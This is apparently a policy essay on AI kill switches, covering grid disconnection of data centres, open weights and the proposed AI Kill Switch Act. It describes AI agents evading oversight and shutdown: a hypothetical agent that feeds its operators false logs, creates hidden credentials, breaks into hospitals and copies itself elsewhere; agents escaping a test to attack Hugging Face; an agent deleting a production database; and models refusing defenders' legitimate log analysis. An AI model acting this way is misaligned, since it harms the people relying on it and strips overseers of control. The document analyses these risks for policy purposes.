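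Shutting down one building may also not be enough. There is "no single plug to pull," as Axios put it, because the most capable systems run across many computers in several places.

Most narrow stops are easy to reverse. Credentials are harder to restore than accounts, because every program that used an old key will fail until somebody gives it the new one. A withdrawn model can return within hours if nobody objects. Fable took 18 days to return because Anthropic had to build a new filter and satisfy the government.

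A network cut is harder to complete than a power cut, but it keeps the machines running, so investigators can still study the logs and whatever is in memory.

### An agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues base their argument on a moderately dangerous agent, because in a civilizational emergency officials might disregard the legal obstacles. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a model for private use and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on rented capacity in a data centre that also houses other companies' machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

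The usual ways of stopping the agent fail. It gives the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. It creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. The developer can't switch the agent off because it licensed out the model and controls neither the firm's version nor the machines running it.

The data centre's operator could still unplug only the firm's machines, which would be easy to undo. But the operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, or the agent may have compromised the operator's systems. The firm would presumably object if its logs looked normal, and the operator might fear a lawsuit. A court order could overcome a refusal, but getting one takes time.

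Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could instead cut the power both quickly and lawfully, and they call the grid "at best a weak backstop". American electricity law does not provide for such an urgent disconnection, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). The law's drafters did not imagine that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

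American authorities can already cut off data centres from the grid, but these powers exist to keep homes supplied with electricity, not to stop AI systems. A Texas law lets utilities disconnect large, noncritical users when the grid is in trouble, according to pv magazine. During a heatwave in July 2026, a federal emergency order covered cutting supply to data centres with backup generators as a last resort, according to ReliabilityFirst, which monitors the reliability of part of the American grid. Because the federal order applied to data centres that could run without the grid, using it against a rogue agent might leave the agent running.

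Colgan and colleagues argue that so many safeguards could fail together because a hostile system would try to make them fail, for example by deceiving or coercing the people who might order a shutdown. Their scenario is a thought experiment, but parts of it have precedents, since AI agents have already obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about. They also criticize current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

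### When a data centre loses the grid

Even a lawful order might not stop the computers, because they have backup power. When grid voltage falters, batteries take over at once and can last until a backup generator starts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. An engineer who designs these systems wrote in Power Magazine that the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction."

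The Brown paper refers to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. Northern Virginia alone has had three since 2024. On 10 July 2024 a power line fault caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, and data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. Another 1,500 megawatts switched over in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 a line failed and about 3,800 megawatts left the grid, the largest such event the regional grid operator, PJM, has experienced, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

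In 2024 and 2026, at least, the data centres disconnected themselves from the grid because their equipment avoids unsteady voltage. These events are good evidence that data centres can lose grid power without switching off, but nobody was trying to stop them, so we can't infer much from them about what a determined utility could do. To stop the computers, a utility would also need someone to shut down the generators, or would have to wait for the fuel to run out.

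Some data centres don't need the grid. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) cites a tracker listing about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation already powering American data centres and another 90 gigawatts announced or planned. Companies may never build much of that 90, but they are paying extra for off-grid power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, so off-grid generation will probably grow.

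Cutting the power can also disturb the grid. When the data centres disconnected in July 2026, electricity supply suddenly exceeded demand, and voltage and frequency jumped. The high voltage then caused a second group of data centres, using more than 1,000 megawatts, to switch to backup power. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, so disconnecting one ordinary data centre should be manageable.

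Reconnecting them also takes some care. In 2026 the customers were back on the grid within 30 minutes, but in 2024 about 1,260 megawatts stayed off for hours. Many of those data centres had a system that switches the building to backup power after a set number of voltage dips, typically three in a minute, and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. NERC warned that bringing back a large amount of demand in an uncontrolled way could itself cause problems.

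### What no stop can undo

All these stops work on machines or accounts that somebody has identified. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and run them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Taking the file off its own website and asking others to do the same may slow the spread but won't affect anyone who already has it. Theft can put a model equally far out of reach, and in the Brown scenario an ordinary licence was enough. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the copies could be in smaller and less conspicuous places than the data centre that produced the model.

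The speed of a stop therefore matters as much as whether people can reverse it. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance each hour of copying itself to a machine that nobody knows about. An engineer who stops it after an hour has an 80% chance of stopping it completely. If she has to wait a day for a court order, the chance falls to about 0.5%, even though the stop is just as easy to undo.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a forum post, describes an exercise in Washington in which players responded to a conspicuously rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world. Doing this properly took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players lost. The result depended on what the game's designers and players thought an AI could do. Colgan and colleagues also accept, in principle, that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that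 can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

A stop also can't reverse what the agent has already done. In the Brown scenario, banks might recover some of the payments, and the hospitals could rebuild their computers, but if the agent had published patients' records, nobody could make them private again.

Because these losses are permanent, a missed stop can resemble a nuclear launch. Officers know when they have launched a missile, whereas a company may learn of an agent's escape days later. But many missed stops, unlike a launch, can be corrected. If an agent sends customers the wrong invoices for a day, the company can stop it the next morning and send the right ones.

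### What a stop can destroy

A sudden stop loses whatever the machines have not saved. Someone training a model can usually go back to the last saved copy and repeat a few hours of work. Stopping agents while they are changing other people's systems can do more damage, as in the earlier example of the hospital's half-moved records. Switching off a whole data center is worse still, because it interrupts the software of every firm that uses it, including firms that had no reason to prepare for a stop.

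Withdrawing a model interrupts every service built on it at once, so its customers can't cover for one another. A hospital that loses its software can normally send patients elsewhere, but not if the neighbouring hospitals depend on the same model. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and urges organizations to plan for one.

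Reliable figures on this kind of harm are scarce. Even when users lost Fable in June, which led to complaints and a lawsuit, apparently nobody carefully measured the harm to them. A good estimate would have to compare them with similar people who used other models, and allow for work they caught up on later. The June loss would also be a poor guide to the effects of a broader stop, because most of Fable's users could fall back on Anthropic's older models.

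A stop can also take away AI tools that people need to defend against an attack. Hugging Face had a version of this problem in July, while it was investigating the intrusion by OpenAI's models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first sent its logs to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

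Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The attacker had taken more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media. Hugging Face estimates that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

Opus and Fable had not been shut down, but they were no more useful for this task than if they had been. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* reports that the filters held back the defender while the attacking models ran with reduced safeguards for a test. Anthropic had just added a stricter filter to Fable, which may have contributed to the refusals, though Opus refused too.

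Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need tools almost as good as the best models "within hours or even minutes". His company promotes open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It finished its investigation, so the refusals probably only delayed its defence. Still, Hugging Face sensibly advises companies to test a capable model and have it ready on their own computers before an attack.

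That advice depends on the same fact that makes published weights dangerous: no company or government can switch them off remotely. Hugging Face could rely on GLM-5.2 for this reason, and so can an attacker. If a government withdrew the best commercial models during a wave of attacks, attackers using open models could continue, while defenders without a substitute would lose their tools. The case for withdrawal is much stronger when the attacking agent runs on the model being withdrawn.

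### Should a broader stop need more people?

Suspending one account can fairly safely be called recoverable, but the claim becomes weaker as more people depend on whatever is being stopped. Broader stops should also require more evidence, because withdrawing a model harms all the other customers even if the suspicion is correct, while suspending an account does needless harm only if the customer was innocent. The simple formula for the evidence threshold leaves out this harm to other customers.

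Suppose one customer's agent may be about to do 1,000 units of damage. Suspending the account would prevent 900 of them and do 1 unit of harm if the customer was innocent, so the company should suspend it once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%. Withdrawing the model as well would prevent the remaining 100 but do 20 units of harm to other customers whether or not the agent was dangerous, so it is worth doing only if the chance of danger is above 20%. If the agent has other accounts, so that suspending one would achieve nothing, withdrawing the model would prevent all 1,000 units of damage and the threshold falls to 2%.

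So the company should normally choose the narrowest stop that will work. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking which measure would halt the incident with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to contact them. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows measures short of a shutdown, such as throttling a system.

Requiring more people to agree to a broader stop is reasonable up to a point, because a needless broad stop does more harm and attackers have more to gain from controlling the switch. For example, one engineer could be allowed to suspend an account alone but need a colleague's agreement to withdraw a model.

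But people often need the broad stop because the narrow ones have failed, and by then they may have little time. Suppose again that the agent has a 20% chance each hour of copying itself elsewhere. If the company tries four stops in turn, spends an hour on each and only the last one works, there is a 59% chance that the agent has escaped by then. If it orders all four at once and they take an hour, the chance is 20%. The difference would be larger if the first attempt alerted the agent and it hurried to copy itself. Each extra signatory is also one more person the agent could deceive into refusing.

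A company could deal with this by raising the evidence threshold more steeply than the number of signatures. Any two people from a group on call day and night might be enough to withdraw a model, if written rules specify what evidence they must have seen, such as proof that the agent is using accounts nobody knew about. Similar evidence could also justify skipping the narrow stops.

For stops beyond the company's own systems, preparation probably matters more than the number of signatures. The engineer on night duty needs to know whom to call at the data centre, and the centre's operator needs to know beforehand that the law allows it to act on her call. If she has to find a judge first, it will make little difference whether her company required one signature or three.

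## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act would let one US official order an AI company to stop a system without first going to a judge. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. He would be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have just elected him to their fourth most senior post there.

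### When the government could order a stop

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), whose text Lieu has published, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could range from suspending one account to shutting the system down. Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto it. One person could therefore authorize an order, as was the case with the June order that took two Anthropic models offline.

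Any of four events would count as a covered incident:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights.

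Events during red-teaming "or other structured testing" do not count.

This seems to combine a low authorization threshold with a high evidence threshold, since one official can act alone but only after something has gone wrong. The official could not act on the engineer's one-in-200 suspicion, or even on a 60% chance that a model was about to help someone make a nerve agent.

In other ways the evidence threshold is low. Only the second trigger requires any harm, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* summarized the power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The fourth trigger is very broad. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April while trying to fix a problem with its credentials. If that counts as a high-stakes setting,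 the secretary could have ordered the company behind the model to act, and might have argued that a shutdown was proportionate.

The bill also doesn't specify how sure the secretary must be that the incident happened. This matters most for the third and fourth triggers, because people often can't tell what an AI system intended. The secretary could therefore issue an order on weak evidence of a minor event, but not on strong evidence of an approaching disaster.

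Under the earlier formula, the case for a stop depends on the damage it would still prevent, and a past incident is only evidence of that. If a model contributes to ten deaths and its developer then withdraws it and repairs the fault, an incident has occurred, but a shutdown order would prevent nothing. The requirement that the action be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy" should rule out most such orders. It can't help when the danger is immediate but no incident has happened yet.

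Supporters tend to describe a lower threshold than the bill sets. In Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm." The bill, however, uses "credible risk" in a passage about the rules for companies. When writing those rules, the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to respond to a credible risk in stages, for example by slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version.

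So a company might have to be able to act on a risk, while the secretary could compel it to act only after an incident. A decent argument for this is that the company usually knows its system better and can undo its own mistake without anyone's permission, while a mistaken or malicious government order is harder to reverse. But the arrangement fails when a company sees the risk and does nothing.

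Congress could let the secretary order narrow measures in response to a credible risk while still requiring an incident before a full shutdown. The bill already comes close to this. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of an incident, but no clause requires them to suspend it when asked.

### Would it have applied in June or July?

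According to Lieu's announcement, the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the June order and the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is unclear whether either would have counted as a covered incident.

Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI could have argued that the exemption for structured testing applied. The government could have replied that the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so the two sides might have been arguing while the agents were still running. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exemption as soon as a system gets outside its test.

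In June, Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to do what they asked. Nobody has shown that the model killed anyone, hid anything or pursued a goal of its own, so on the public evidence Homeland Security probably could not have ordered a shutdown.

Lieu cites the June episode in arguing for his bill, writing that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered "no defined risk thresholds, no graduated options." That is a fair criticism of the export letter, but the bill would leave the Commerce Department's export powers as they are. Officials who found the new evidence threshold inconvenient could send another letter like the one in June. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the Act the only way to stop a model in an emergency, which any administration would probably resist.

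Many dangerous systems would also fall outside the Act. It covers AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous calendar year. These limits exempt small firms, but they would also exempt a new company whose first large model spread quickly, at least until the following January.

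The mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario, whose agent broke into hospitals, would probably earn too little to be covered by the bill. The model's developer might be covered, but ordering the developer to stop the model would achieve nothing if the developer could not switch off the firm's copy. In an article on his office's website, Rep. Ted Lieu says the bill as written would not affect models with public weights, which he calls a difficult problem. The secretary could revise the definitions every year, and would have to consider how companies make their weights available. But a new definition would not help anyone switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

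### After the order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its *telemetry*, the records of what the system did. This keeps the stop recoverable in a narrow sense, since the model could be switched back on and the evidence could be investigated. The company would also have to tell users how the order affected them, as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check this, inspecting the site if necessary.

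The company could challenge the order, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

| Time | What the company can do | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 48 hours of the order | Ask the secretary to reconsider | The company loses this chance and the order stands |
| Within five days of that request | Wait for the secretary's answer | The request fails and the order stands |
| Within 60 days of the order | Ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order | The company loses this chance too and the order stands |
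| After 60 days | Nothing that the bill provides for | The order stands |

The system always stays off by default. This protects against missed stops, much as a reactor's trip breakers do when they lose current. Neither a company's complaint nor an official's failure to answer would, on its own, allow a dangerous system to restart.

But after a reactor trip, the owner can show that it has found the cause. Under the bill, the company must ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, when it may barely know what happened. In June, Anthropic needed more than two weeks to train a new filter and satisfy the government. A company that took that long would have missed the deadline. It could still go to court, but the judges would probably consider whether the order was lawful when the secretary issued it, not whether the repaired model was now safe.

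The company would also be asking the same official who signed the order, who could refuse by staying silent and so avoid explaining a weak decision. The court is the only independent check, and the text doesn't seem to require the company to wait for the secretary's answer before going there. Federal appeals courts can normally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, but judges may be reluctant to do that when a secretary tells them that a dangerous AI system is involved.

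The introduced text contains no expiry date and no test for lifting an order. The secretary could presumably lift it at any time, for any reason, or never. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, the secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but the bill does not call for standards for restarting them.

The secretary would have to report each order and the determination behind it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption is reasonable for details of a security flaw, but it would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified, a difficulty they had in June.

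### Fines and faulty switches

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day after a hearing. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. Whether $20 million a day is enough to deter a company depends on its revenue. A company that earned $500 million a year from its model, the minimum for the Act to apply, would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would quickly ruin it. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would take in more each day than it paid in fines, before counting its other costs. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which would probably worry a large company more.

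The bill is more lenient about broken switches. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. That is sensible for a minor lapse such as a late form, but a company whose off switch failed in an emergency might also escape a fine by repairing it three weeks later. A faulty switch can also go unnoticed, as Salem's trip breakers did. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems but does not mention rehearsing a stop, though the secretary could probably require rehearsals when writing the rules.

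A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. The secretary could act sooner on information from someone else, and could issue subpoenas. But if only the company knew, the government's emergency power might be useless for two weeks. The Hugging Face intrusion showed how much agents can do in that time. A first notice within hours, followed by the full report, would suit an emergency power better.

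### Other proposals in Congress and Britain

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Senate can still take up the bill by its ordinary, much slower procedure.

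Kennedy's approach removes the danger that an official might stop a model for political reasons, or that a company might comply with a mistaken order and be unable to get it lifted. But a company could still ignore a danger because stopping would be expensive. Kennedy's bill would help an engineer who wants to stop a system but can't, unless the obstacle is that managers refuse.

Paul objected that Congress did not understand the technology well enough and that an open-ended requirement might reach every part of the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. The House bill largely addresses this, since its cost and revenue limits would exclude almost every medical program. But a hospital whose program runs on a large company's model would still lose the program if the model were stopped. The secretary would have to consider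 the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat that duty.

Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because another study might cause more delay. They faced the same choice as an engineer deciding whether to wait for more information. Congress could amend Kennedy's bill fairly easily later, which weakens the case for waiting, but companies could not so easily recover what they had spent rebuilding their systems.

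A separate draft by Senate negotiators goes further than either kill switch bill in one respect. It would give AI firms a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If the government blocked a model before its release, no hospital would yet depend on it, so a mistake would do less harm than shutting down a popular product, which could justify acting on weaker evidence. But officials would also have less evidence about a model that has never been in use, and nobody outside the company would notice if blocking it prevented the discovery of a useful medicine.

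Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, has a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence outright, which would remove the need for case-by-case decisions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, has introduced a bipartisan safety bill covering national security, civil liberties and labour. In mid-September, senators from both parties expected none of these bills to move, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Lieu's bill has the same weakness, since it mostly makes the secretary wait for an incident before acting.

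Congress must also decide how far states can set their own rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on oversight of the most powerful AI, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would instead keep state laws that protect people more than federal law does. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the revised text had not appeared. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. Strict state incident-reporting rules could help with his bill's 15-day gap. But if several states could also order shutdowns, a model might have to stay off until the most worried state was satisfied, the same problem as when one objector can stop a system again after every restart.

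*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The remark in the title refers to superintelligences created in the US, and a British switch would do little about those. That is a better argument against Britain slowing its own AI development alone than against an emergency power. A British order could still cut off a dangerous foreign model from British hospitals and power companies. In June an American order did the same to British users without any British official's agreement, so Britain is already subject to a kill switch it doesn't control.

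### A second signature

The main arguments for giving the power to one official are speed and having a procedure in place before an emergency. Lieu compares a kill switch to the government's powers to pull contaminated food and dangerous toys off the market and to order car recalls. He also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported making companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. The poll is good evidence that voters support building the switch, but weak evidence of who they think should be able to order a company to use it. In a car recall, the manufacturer also repairs the defect so that the owner can go on driving, whereas Lieu's bill includes no process for returning a system to use.

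In Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier find it unclear what a kill switch would shut off, who would use it and when. Lieu's bill settles who would use it, but is less clear about what would be shut off. "Shut down" might mean only withdrawing a model from the public, or it might also mean stopping the company's own researchers from using it and halting copies on other firms' computers. An order could specify this, but engineers need to know beforehand what they may have to switch off. The four triggers for a shutdown are a real improvement on June, though the fourth could cover many ordinary malfunctions.

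Congress could guard against a rash or vindictive secretary by requiring the commerce secretary or the director of national intelligence to agree, instead of merely giving an opinion. This would catch some personal mistakes. But all three officials work for the same president, who can dismiss any of them, so requiring their agreement would add little protection if he wanted to punish a company. A technical body or a judge would be more independent but slower. In the earlier example of an agent that might copy itself elsewhere, spending six more hours persuading a judge would cut the chance of stopping it completely from 80% to about 21%.

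The second approval could come afterwards. In emergencies, American surveillance law already lets the attorney general authorize wiretapping and then apply to a court within seven days. An AI order could take effect on one signature and need a judge's approval within a week to continue. The judge would have more evidence than the secretary had on the first day, and the government would have to produce it. The authorization threshold would be low for the first week and higher for a longer stop.

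Requiring a second signature does not protect against an attacker who deceives everyone. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. To work in that situation, a switch would have to bypass the passwords, which would make it a target for theft. Lieu's bill avoids part of this danger by leaving the switch with the company. A hacker who got into the department's computers could not shut a model down directly, but he might still send the company a forged order. Missile crews use codes to check that an order is genuine, but the bill has no equivalent, though the secretary could add one by rule.

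An attacker might also provoke a covered incident by planting instructions that trick someone else's agent into disobeying its operator. This would be harder than reporting a minor jailbreak, but a rival or a hostile state might manage it. Trying the same trick on other models would also be a useful check.

### An expiry date

An order could also lapse after a week unless the secretary renewed it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, each day offline does 1 unit of harm, and restarting a dangerous model does 1,000. Suppose too that the department can find out within the week whether the model is dangerous, but that without an expiry date, an order nobody reviews lasts 60 days. If the model is safe, the expiry date ends the shutdown 53 days sooner. Since there is a 95% chance that it is safe, this reduces expected harm by about 50 units. If the model is dangerous, there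 is perhaps a 2% chance that the department forgets to renew the order and the company restarts the model. Given the 5% chance of danger, this adds 1 unit of expected harm.

With these numbers, the order should expire. The answer would change only if restarting a dangerous model did more than about 50,000 units of harm. Restarting a system that might escape permanently could do that much harm, so a single rule for every order would be a mistake. Congress could make orders expire by default and allow longer ones, with a judge's approval, when the secretary can show that a restart might do irreparable damage.

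Expiry would also be less dangerous here than in the earlier example of one officer's six-hour stop, which ended with the system restarting automatically. When a government order lapses, the system stays off until someone at the company decides to restart it. This protection is limited, since the company may be losing millions of dollars a day and may have disagreed with the order from the start.

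Expiry alone also doesn't tell the company what it must fix, and a secretary could keep renewing a bad order every week. The order could state what the company must show before the system returns, such as that a repaired filter passes named tests. The company could then apply whenever it had the evidence, and a refusal would need written reasons that a court could examine. Officials might need a few days to decide on the right test. In June, Lieu had to ask what the commerce secretary's conditions were, but his bill would not require the next secretary to set any.
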